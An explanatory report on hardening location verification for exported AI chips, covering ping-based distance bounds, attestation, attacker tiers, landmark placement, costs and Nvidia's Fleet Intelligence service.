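# Hardening AI chip location verification: what it costs and which attackers it stops

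## How a chip's location is checked, and who tries to defeat the check

Location verification means checking where a chip is without relying on the owner's word. Interest in it comes mostly from export controls on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States first restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips in 2022, chiefly to limit China's supply. A seller can examine a buyer's papers before a shipment leaves, but has little means of telling whether the chips are still in a foreign data centre a year after they arrive. Smugglers exploit this by buying through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover, then moving the chips on. Moving a legally exported chip to a user or country where the rules do not permit it is called diversion. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI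 Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs the controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

BIS can send inspectors, but inspections take a lot of labour and money. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare them with document checks, video inspections, random demands to send a chip back, and a remote method that times the chip's answers over the internet. They rate the effectiveness of three location checks as high, and only the remote one is not invasive for the data centre. It is called delay-based or ping-based location verification, after pings, the short test messages that network engineers use to measure delay.

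The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also a think tank, advises against relying on satellite positioning, although it is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) point out that researchers built a working attack on GPS for about $200, and that metal and radio interference in a data centre would often leave a chip with no usable signal. Locating a chip by nearby cell towers or wifi networks is similarly vulnerable to attack, and a researcher defeated one such system for under $120. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see some promise in newer satellite services with authenticated signals, especially near borders, but chip owners would probably have to install antennas and the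 scheme's operator would have to pay for the service.

### Attestation

Timing an answer is useful only if the answer comes from the right chip. Attestation links the answer to the chip through a statement of the chip's identity and software state, signed with the chip's own secret key. The manufacturer or regulator keeps the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one.

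The technique is older than the export-control debate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of Google, which uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. According to IAPS, AI chips from Nvidia and AMD already carry security modules that could probably do the signing after a firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary but successful prototype on Nvidia's H100. They add that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, in which Nvidia-run servers do the timing. This version will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

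A verifier can infer a chip's location only from how long its signed message takes to arrive. The attestation itself doesn't reveal the location, because a chip can sign a message equally well in Shenzhen or Singapore.

### From delay to distance

The timing falls to a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. A single check goes like this:

1. The landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before.
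2. The chip signs the challenge with its attestation key and returns the result.
3. The landmark notes the round-trip time, which is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, and checks the signature.
4. The landmark, or a central server behind it, converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could possibly be.

The random number prevents anyone from recording an answer and reusing it. Because the timing relies on the landmark's clock, the chip does not need a trustworthy one, which removes one thing an owner might tamper with.

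The conversion in step 4 rests on the speed of light in glass. In an optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which comes to 200 kilometres per millisecond. So

*D* ≤ 200 × *T*

where *D* is the distance from landmark to chip in kilometres and *T* is the one-way delay in milliseconds. A landmark actually measures the round trip, and the same bound then reads *D* ≤ 100 × the round-trip time. It makes no difference if the outward leg is quicker than the return leg, because the two together still have to cover the distance twice. Nor does it matter for the safety of the bound how long the chip spends on computing its signature. Extra time of any kind only makes *D* larger.

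IAPS works through an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in central Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the one-way delay between data centres in the two cities averages 4.665 ms. Multiplying by 200 km per ms gives a maximum distance of 933 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka excludes China, so the chip is not there. North Korea is theoretically possible at that distance, but unlikely because its network connections to the rest of the world are poor. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay to Osaka rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers Japan, much of China and other territory. The regulator cannot conclude that the chip is in China, only that the check has failed to show it is elsewhere.

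Both circles are much too large because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues along the way. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,370 km away. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply sets a maximum distance to the chip, since bad routing can only add delay. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a congested link or an owner adding delay on purpose could also cause it.

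How to treat slow replies is therefore a policy decision, and the proposals mostly put the burden on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the measurements cannot rule out a restricted country, a regulator could assume that the chip is in one. IAPS proposes a milder response, with further investigation and possibly limits on what the chip can do until the owner explains the slow reply. Under either proposal, the owner gains nothing by delaying replies, but an honest owner with a bad connection looks the same as a smuggler.

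The burden also determines how strict the assumed signal speed should be. Microwave and satellite laser links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a regulator who wanted a bound that no technology could beat would multiply the delay by 300. For the Tokyo chip, 4.665 × 300 gives a radius of about 1,400 km, which puts Shanghai, at 1,370 km, inside the circle. The check can then no longer clear the chip, even though it is still in Tokyo and its owner has done nothing wrong. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought such failures might occur in more than half of all cases. A landmark in Tokyo would allow the check to clear this chip, so a stricter speed requires a denser network of landmarks.

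The check described so far tests only whether a chip could be in a forbidden place. To estimate where the chip actually is, software can draw a circle around each of several landmarks and find where the circles overlap, or calculate the most likely location from past delays. These estimates are more informative than an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark, but easier to manipulate. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and others in which added delay moved a target's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Added delay cannot do this to the narrower check, because it only enlarges the circle and makes the chip fail the test. Enforcing export controls mostly requires only the narrower check.

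The check also has little effect on the owner's privacy. It reveals which chip answered and how far from the landmark it could be, but nothing about the work the chip is doing. A trusted processor beside the chip could limit this further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the processor could measure its own position and release only the claim that it is in an allowed area, or delay its replies so that they are just fast enough to prove that claim.

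A more serious limitation is that a chip must be powered on and connected to a network before it can respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based verification reveals little about chips during shipping and storage, so a chip that a broker diverts on the way to the customer goes undetected until someone installs it, and then appears as a chip that never reported.

### What there is to attack

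Someone who wants a chip in a restricted country to appear to be in a permitted one can attack the chip and its key, the network path, or the landmarks.

The chip's attestation key is an attacker's most valuable target, because inferring distance from delay assumes that the machine answering is the one being checked. O'Gara and colleagues observe that if an owner could read the key and install it in a second device in a permitted country, that device could answer every challenge on the first one's behalf. The landmark's measurement would be accurate, but for the wrong machine. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die, the piece of silicon itself, where extracting it would take highly specialised tools. However, CNAS warns that designers of commercial security features do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker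 who holds the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that current trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor in which sensitive code runs, are not secure against physical attack.

The difficulty of defeating the check on many chips depends largely on whether the attacker must repeat the work for each one. If every extraction takes weeks in a laboratory, a smuggler with a thousand chips must repeat those weeks of work a thousand times. A class break, meaning an attack that works on every chip of a type at little extra cost per chip once someone has developed it, would remove the need for that repetition.

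On the network path, an attacker can make replies slower or faster. Slowing them backfires if the regulator counts slow replies against the chip's owner. The usual suggestion for speeding them up is to lease dark fibre, spare optical cable reserved for the customer's private use, which avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimates that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave, to Gdansk in Poland, and considers it well within reach of anyone with moderate resources.

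Dark fibre can make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is, as IAPS describes, if the system estimates distance from typical internet delays. But the simple formula already assumes that the signal travels in a straight line at the full speed of light in glass, which no leased cable of ordinary glass can beat. The minimum from Shanghai to Osaka is about 6.9 ms one way. A private line could bring the 24.24 ms down towards that figure, but not to the Tokyo chip's 4.665 ms. Dark fibre is therefore a threat where the regulator has set a generous time limit to spare honest owners, or where the border is near. Kaliningrad and Gdansk are about 100 km apart, half a millisecond in fibre, and ordinary network equipment can easily hide a difference that small. Links that carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum would beat the simple formula, but they require much more effort, and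 converting between cable and radio or laser uses up part of the time saved.

Landmarks are ordinary computers in rented racks, with the usual vulnerabilities. Someone who controls a landmark, or only its clock, can make it report any delay they choose without touching the chip or the network. Attackers can also temporarily disable landmarks by flooding them with traffic. IAPS worries most about landmarks inside the state that wants to defeat the check, where that state's agents could physically reach the machines.

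Vendors can combine four measures to make the location check harder to defeat. Repeated attestation challenges the chip at intervals, so a chip that passes in Singapore in January and then moves must pass again in February. Redundant landmarks are several servers that time the same chip, so that one corrupt server or bad route does not determine the result alone. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure whose manufacturing variations give each device its own response, which can serve as an identity or be used to derive a key. Tamper-resistant packaging surrounds the chip with a barrier that shows when somebody has opened it (tamper evidence), is hard to open (tamper resistance) or reacts when opened, for example by erasing the keys (tamper response).

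The first two of these protect the measurement, and the last two protect its link to a particular piece of silicon. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* makes a version of that link without a secret key, using a physical fingerprint of the hardware to tie the timing to one die. For packaging, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure around both the AI chip and a secure processor, in which an attempt to extract the private key might cause the chip to destroy itself. Location verification does not strictly need that much protection. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the device must be able to attest reliably to its own identity, and better physical protection of the key makes the result much more trustworthy. How much protection the key needs depends on the attacker.

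### Three tiers of attacker

The lowest tier is the gray-market smuggler, a reseller or broker with false papers and no laboratory. His budget is limited by the profit margin on a shipment. He knows freight, customs forms and company registration. He can buy a ready-made device or follow someone else's instructions, but he cannot develop an attack on silicon. He has physical access to the chips, but often only for a few weeks and while they are boxed. He wants to avoid prison, but if a regulator learns only months after the sale that the chips are in the wrong country, he may already have closed his company.

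An organised network has funding, shell companies, hired engineers and access to data centres. It can afford a leased line and can spread the cost of an engineering project over thousands of chips. Unlike the broker, it has a continuing operation to protect, and would lose suppliers, bank accounts and front companies if discovered. Such networks already work to deceive inspectors. A 2026 indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had dummy servers fitted with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already in China.

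The most capable attacker is the state service, an intelligence service or state-backed laboratory with specialist equipment and insiders, perhaps at the chip vendor or a telephone company. It wants the chips for their computing power, so their resale value does not limit its budget. It has little fear of discovery, which might bring a diplomatic protest but would not lead to arrests.

These tiers differ less in their access to the hardware than in what they can do with it and how much they mind being caught. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, held that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. They contrast this with the security modules that banks used to check PINs. A service engineer could have defeated a module over two visits, but this did not worry the banks, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer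 room and controlled visits closely. An exported AI chip has no such supervision, because the owner of the room may well be the person with a motive to cheat, whether that is a broker's customer or a ministry.

Attacks developed in one tier can also spread to another. A state service that had developed a class break could give it to a network, or a network could sell a finished tool to brokers. The skill of the person holding the chip would then matter very little.

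### The published scales

The most relevant existing scale for classifying attackers comes from CNAS, and IAPS adopts it for location verification. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Minimally adversarial attackers, such as a US technology company, spend little and are very averse to discovery. Covertly adversarial attackers, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. Openly adversarial attackers, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agencies, spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery. IAPS matches the minimal setting with basic security measures, the covert one with exceptionally secure software or hardware, and the open one with provably secure software or hardware.

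Abraham and others at IBM published an older scale in 1991, which Anderson and Kuhn quote in full. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with incomplete knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and often highly sophisticated tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, which may include class II attackers. The scale ranks attackers by competence and does not account for whether they mind being found out.

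*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the policy institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of operational capacity for attackers trying to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The levels run from opportunistic criminals out for money to highly resourced state operations, according to a page of the same name by Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors. The top level is about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a single operation with up to $1 billion. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since reused the five levels for protecting research secrets. The levels are more specific about money and people than the other scales, but they were designed for a setting in which the thief has to break into somebody else's building or network. A diverted chip is already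 in the attacker's building, so an attacker at a given level can probably do more against it.

Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, instead scores the attack. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity for access and equipment that an attack requires, and the total gives the attack potential that the product can withstand. For smart cards, they have scored discovering an attack separately from repeating it, which is nearly the same as asking whether a class break exists.

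Roughly, the tiers and scales line up as follows. The placements are approximate, particularly in the middle column.

| Scale | What it sorts by | Gray-market smuggler | Organised network | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Spending and willingness to be caught | No clean fit | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
| IBM, in Anderson and Kuhn | Knowledge, tools and funding | Class I at most | Class II, or III if rich enough | Class III |
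| Nevo and colleagues | People, skill and budget of an operation | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
| Common Criteria | Effort that an attack takes | Attacks with a low score | Attacks with a moderate score | Attacks with a high score |

On CNAS's scale, the attackers who spend least are also the most afraid of being caught. Smugglers don't fit this pattern. A smuggler's budget puts him in the minimally adversarial group, but he is already breaking the law and has far less to lose from being caught than a US technology company with lawyers and shareholders. IAPS reasons that insecure methods such as GPS will probably be enough for minimally adversarial users, because the threat of punishment deters them from cheating. This reasoning fails for a smuggler, since that threat has not stopped him so far and $200 of spoofing equipment is a trivial expense on a shipment of AI chips.

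Moving the smuggler up to the covertly adversarial group would demand too much security. That group calls for exceptionally secure hardware, but because he cannot open a chip, the check only needs to withstand cheap equipment and false papers. This is a much lower standard, though GPS still cannot meet it. He can also leave the chip unconnected to any landmark so that it stops responding, an option that none of the scales covers because it is not an attack. The regulator would then know that a chip was missing, but whether the smuggler's customer would care depends on whether the chip keeps working after it stops responding.

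## Repeated attestation: the cheapest measure and its limits

Repeated attestation costs the vendor the least of the four measures. Recent AI chips contain the hardware for it, and Nvidia already offers a service that attests its customers' newest chips once a day.

### One cycle on a data-centre GPU

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the company's public documents describe their attestation in enough detail to follow one cycle. A program called an agent runs on the server that houses the GPU. It carries messages between the GPU and a verifier, which is usually a service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia and the *Introduction* to its attestation tool give roughly these steps:

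1. The verifier issues a fresh challenge. Intel, whose own verification service also accepts Nvidia GPUs, uses a random number of 32 bytes.
2. The agent collects measurements from the GPU. These are hashes, short digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings, and any change to the firmware changes its hash.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the challenge together with its attestation key.
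4. The verifier checks the certificate that accompanies the reply, which is Nvidia's signed confirmation that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks whether Nvidia has since revoked that certificate.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces for each build of the firmware. In its *Architecture Overview*, Nvidia calls these “golden” measurements. The result is a pass or a fail.
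6. The service stores the result with the time of the check.

An auditor can later ask for the record. Nvidia's *Signed Inventory Reports* describes a list of a customer's chips that Nvidia signs together with the time the service generated it, so that a third party can confirm nobody has edited the file. The signature doesn't show that the list is complete. If a customer owns 1,000 GPUs but has enrolled only 800, the report will omit the other 200 and its signature will still be valid.

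A landmark still has to time a reply to locate the chip, and timing a full attestation gives an imprecise location. Each millisecond the GPU spends hashing and signing adds 100 km to its possible distance from the landmark, so 10 ms of computation expands the search radius from 300 km to 1,300 km. A vendor could avoid most of this increase by running the firmware check separately and timing only a short signed reply.

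### How often to repeat the check

Repeated attestation reveals three kinds of change within one interval. A chip that has moved and come back online responds from the wrong distance, one with altered firmware returns measurements that do not match, and one in a lorry or a warehouse does not respond.

For diversion, the missing answer matters most, because nobody can move a chip abroad without switching it off. But honest chips also go quiet when a network link fails or a technician takes a server apart, so a regulator has to allow some period of silence before treating it as suspicious. If *I* is the interval between checks and *G* is this grace period, counted from the first missed check, then a chip that disappears just after passing a check raises an alarm after

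*I* + *G*.

With a grace period of a week, hourly checks raise the alarm after seven days and one hour, and daily checks after eight days. Checking 24 times as often therefore brings the alarm forward by only 23 hours. The gain is proportionally larger with a short grace period. With one hour of grace, the alarm comes after two hours instead of 25, but any network fault lasting a couple of hours then triggers the same alarm as smuggling, and a large fleet will have many such false alarms.

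A regulator also seems unlikely to have much use for the extra hours. Dismantling a cluster, moving it across a border and reinstalling it probably takes days at least, and BIS has few inspectors to send. A daily check therefore seems frequent enough to detect diversion. More frequent checks are easier to justify for detecting altered firmware, since an owner could change the firmware after one check and restore it before the next. Even then, checks at unpredictable times would probably help more than frequent checks on a fixed schedule.

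Nvidia's agent attests at a similar frequency. Its *Configuration* page gives a default of one attestation every 24 hours and a minimum interval of five minutes. The agent updates its hardware inventory every hour and sends health data every minute, with up to three retries if a transmission fails.

The load on the verifier is small at any of these intervals. The averages below are for a fleet of one million chips and assume a round figure of 20 kilobytes of total traffic per check, covering the challenge, a signed set of measurements and the certificates.

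| Interval | Checks per second | Average traffic | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,333 | 533 megabits per second | 5,760 gigabytes |
| 1 hour | 278 | 44 megabits per second | 480 gigabytes |
| 1 day | 12 | 1.9 megabits per second | 20 gigabytes |

A home broadband line could carry the traffic for hourly checks. If messages were five times larger than estimated, hourly checks would need about 220 megabits per second, which is still trivial for a company that runs data centres. These averages assume that the service spreads its checks over the interval. If a million agents all reported at midnight, peak traffic would be much higher.

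Outages are a more serious constraint than traffic. If the verifier fails, every chip in the fleet misses its check, and the regulator learns nothing about them until the service returns. Owners can reduce this dependence by running a verifier on their own premises, but Intel notes that its local verifier still relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. A regulator also has less reason to trust a result from a verifier on the owner's premises, unless the evidence goes to someone else as well.

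Air-gapped sites, which are cut off from the internet for security, cannot answer a distant landmark. Nvidia's *Usage* page describes an offline mode in which the agent writes its data to files, but a file that the owner hands over later contains no measured delay. Someone has to visit such a site, or the owner has to connect the chips briefly at agreed times. Attestation still helps during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers may forge serial numbers, and suggest that inspectors check the printed numbers first and then confirm a chip's identity by having it attest while running.

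### What it costs

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware for delay-based verification would cost under $1 million, or less than a dollar per chip if spread over a million chips. The vendor would have to give each chip a unique, securely stored secret key, build a narrow interface for answering challenges, and write the software that communicates with the landmarks. On chips that already have attestation hardware, much of this exists and the vendor needs no new silicon.

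The figure deserves some caution because it rests on a single outside estimate. Avellar and Grunewald take it from IAPS, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also attributes its figure of under a million dollars to IAPS researchers. The estimate covers only development, not the cost of maintaining the software for years, answering customers whose chips fail the check, and fixing security flaws. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than $10 per chip on products that sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

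The time needed is more disputed. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Transformer reports that the bill would give vendors 180 days after enactment, which matches an IAPS estimate that a system could be ready in as little as six months. Critics reply that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. This is a good objection to requiring new hardware but a weaker one to requiring a firmware update. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two industry groups, called the bill's tracking requirements “burdensome” and asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation.

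The agent uses few of the customer's computing resources. Nvidia says it should use less than 500 megabytes of memory and less than 1% of the server's processor, and this load falls on the host machine, not on the GPU's calculations.

Confidential computing slows a GPU much more than attestation does, though the two are easy to confuse because they share hardware and certificates. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU keeps a customer's data and model hidden from the server's operator, and has to encrypt whatever enters or leaves the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that H100 GPUs running language models in this mode lost 4 to 8% of their throughput, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. Training can slow down far more, because the GPUs constantly exchange data with each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed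 Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that with four GPUs, each training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for the worst model.

Those figures measure the overhead of encrypting the work. Attestation alone sends a few kilobytes and doesn't change the work, so estimates of the overhead of location verification should not include them. Nvidia's own service separates attestation from encryption. Its installation guide, *RPM Installation*, states that the service's attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

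### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced that service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an opt-in product for data-centre operators who wanted to keep their GPUs running well. Customers install the agent themselves, and it can read data from the machine but cannot change the GPU's settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about that possibility, TRT World reported.

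Fleet Intelligence's agent mostly sends data unrelated to smuggling, including power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors, the links between GPUs, and driver and firmware versions. The service uses this data to produce alerts and inventories and to run a daily integrity check, which operators can also run on demand. By May 2026 Nvidia had made the service generally available for free and published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects.

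The public documents are less clear about how the service locates a chip. TRT World, citing an Nvidia official, reported that it estimates an approximate position from delays to Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compared its accuracy to that of ordinary internet geolocation, which guesses a place from a network address. Such an estimate is easier to distort than a strict upper limit on distance. The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones" that represent a physical or cloud location, but the zone is an optional label that the operator types in when enrolling a machine. A regulator who relied on that label would be trusting the owner to report the location truthfully.

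Much of the documented smuggling involves chips for which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of data-centre GPU, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the last two. Its agent's installation check also accepts the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, again without attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, which traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. They were A100s (Ampere), H100s (Hopper) and AD102-series chips (Ada Lovelace). The H100 has attested successfully in a prototype, so Hopper, at least, does not seem to lack suitable hardware entirely. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring support for Hopper and Ampere.

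The operator can also turn attestation off with one setting, or unenrol a machine, after which the agent sends nothing to Nvidia. These features are reasonable in a maintenance product, and Nvidia recommends unenrolling machines that a customer is retiring. But they mean that a diverted GPU can leave the same trace as a scrapped one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* argued at the launch that opt-in software may do little to stop smugglers.

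Nvidia has since moved towards requiring Fleet Intelligence. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, as chief executive Jensen Huang prepared to answer questions in Congress about Nvidia chips in China, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for “non-US Neocloud providers”, meaning cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Nvidia said that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

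A hundred thousand GPUs is a sizable number for a free monitoring tool but small for an enforcement system. Nvidia says its own cloud service alone has run hundreds of thousands. The figure also doesn't separate chips that attest from Hopper chips that only report their health, so the number under repeated attestation may be well below 100,000.

The requirement has other gaps. It covers only one class of customer, so a shell company can avoid it by presenting itself as a university, a manufacturer or a reseller. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that ignores it. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. If that is still true, Nvidia may not notice a missing chip until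 an audit.

Honest companies still have a reason to comply. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. New US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and he complained that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help win approval. Licensing therefore gives the regulator some leverage that the software alone does not, because a licence can depend on the chips continuing to report.

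### Which attackers it stops

Repeated attestation works best against a careless gray-market smuggler. Suppose a small cloud company in Malaysia enrols 500 GPUs and quietly sells 200 of them. If the buyer starts the servers in China with the attestation agent still running, the chips report from the wrong place within a day. If the seller wipes the machines first, 200 chips stop reporting at the same time, which doesn't look much like ordinary equipment failure.

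The regulator can notice a chip's silence only if it expects the chip to report, so it needs a list of every exported chip and where each one should be. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry for this. Without one, the smuggler's easiest course is to sell the chips in their boxes before anyone has installed the agent, and repeated attestation adds nothing. With one, the chips appear as overdue, though the culprit may be hard to find because, as Erich Grunewald told Transformer, the shell companies used for re-export simply disappear. An alarm after eight days would often come too late to recover the chips, but it could still come in time to stop the next shipment to the same buyer, whereas an inspection a year later would not.

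An organised network faces a harder problem than the smuggler because it wants to keep buying chips. It must ensure that the missing chips still respond to checks, or explain why they don't. Dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case would fail the checks because they hold no attestation key. Forwarding the challenges to the real chips in China would produce valid signatures, but the extra distance would add a detectable delay if the landmarks were close enough and the time limit strict enough. The network could claim that some of its machines were under repair, but it would have to repeat that excuse for every missing chip at every check until someone asked to inspect the chips.

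All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from some current server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A key stored on an AI chip's own die may be better protected. But the owner of an exported chip already has the physical access this technique requires, and both organised networks and individual smugglers could afford the equipment, though a smuggler would still need someone with the skill to use it.

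Once a key has been stolen, checking more often does not help, because a second device with a copy of the key can answer for the chip from a permitted country. The firmware measurements do not help either, because whoever has the key can sign the expected values. If the vendor learns of the theft, it can revoke the certificate, and the copy will then fail step 4, but the vendor cannot detect the theft from the replies. To detect it, a verifier would need evidence that does not depend on a stored key, such as a fingerprint of the hardware.

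A state service can try to steal the keys with better laboratories, and perhaps with insiders at the vendor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined built-in chip security as a way to verify agreements between states that are determined to cheat. It concluded that such features could probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially. The paper considered more ambitious checks than a daily proof of identity, but those checks depend on the same keys and firmware, which the chip's holder might subvert.

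The state may not need to attack anything, because it can install the chips in an air-gapped building where they send no reports. The regulator would know within days that the chips had gone missing and could cut off the company that bought them. But the chips would keep working, because Fleet Intelligence can only read data from a GPU and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch.

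## Landmark servers: how many are needed and what redundancy buys

A single landmark close to a chip can be enough to show that the chip is outside a restricted country. Vendors have reason to add more because several distance limits together confine the chip to a much smaller area than any one does, and because a network with spare landmarks can give the right answer even when somebody has corrupted one of its servers.

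### Overlapping circles

Each landmark's measurement places the chip inside a circle, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each limits the chip to within 600 km. Each circle covers about 1.1 million square kilometres. Their overlap is a lens 200 km wide and about 660 km long, with an area of roughly 90,000 square kilometres, or 8% of one circle. A third landmark off to one side would shorten the lens.

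The landmarks' positions matter as well as their number. *A Game Theoretical Analysis of Localization Security in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010) describes a method in which at least three landmarks surround the device. A dishonest device can delay its answer but cannot send it early. To appear at a false position inside the triangle formed by the landmarks, it would have to seem closer to at least one of them than it is, which would require an early answer.

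Abdou and van Oorschot (2018), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet*, report tests of an internet version with 80 machines and 34 triangles in North America. With 100 rounds of measurement, the false acceptance rate was 1.1% and the false rejection rate was 2.0%. Those rates exclude machines inside a triangle but close to its edge, where the test is less reliable.

A regulator could not surround chips in Taiwan or South Korea without putting landmarks in China, where the state could reach them. Fortunately, clearing a chip does not require surrounding it. Suppose a chip is 500 km from a restricted border, and consider three places for a landmark along the same straight line:

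- Beside the chip, a landmark can clear it if the round trip takes less than 5 ms, since a reply from beyond the border would take at least that long.
- 200 km further from the border, the cut-off is 7 ms. The signal needs 2 ms to cover the distance, which again leaves 5 ms for detours and computing.
- 200 km nearer the border, the cut-off is only 3 ms, and the signal still needs 2 ms. That leaves 1 ms.

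Extra landmarks in a border region are therefore most useful beside the chips or farther back from the border. Those positions are also harder for the neighbouring state to reach.

### Calibrating delay against distance

The speed-of-light formula allows 100 km for each millisecond of round trip, which is too generous because real routes are rarely straight. Calibration replaces the formula with a curve based on measurements. In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) had each landmark ping servers at known places, then drew a curve showing the greatest distance from which a reply came back within any given delay. In their data, round trips of about 30 ms came from servers roughly 400 to 1,500 km away, so the curve allows about 1,500 km for a 30 ms round trip, while the formula would allow 3,000 km.

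Each landmark needs its own delay-to-distance curve, because delays vary by region for reasons other than distance. According to IAPS, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms from Seoul to Bratislava, about nine times as far away.

Single measurements also vary, because a message may wait in a queue. Sheng and colleagues exchanged 20 packets for each measurement and kept only the lowest round-trip time. That value is the best guide to distance because it includes the least waiting, and no trip can take less time than the signal needs to travel. An average would include the delays from every packet. If each packet independently has only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a queue, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will avoid it.

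Packets in a single burst may all encounter the same congestion, so a second burst hours later can help more than a longer first one. More repetition eventually stops helping. Abdou and van Oorschot's method takes a majority vote over many rounds, and its false rejection rate fell from 4.1% with 10 rounds to 2.0% with 100, but did not fall further with 600.

### Strict limits and false alarms

Calibration makes honest machines much less likely to fail the check. Sheng and colleagues tested how often they could confine an honest machine in the United States to within 1,000 km of its stated location. They succeeded for 95% of machines with the calibrated curve, about 85% with the straight line fitted by an older method, and 67% with the speed of light in fibre. IAPS suspects that using the vacuum speed of light would make more than half of honest checks fail, which is consistent with these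 results but is based on informal experiments with other landmarks.

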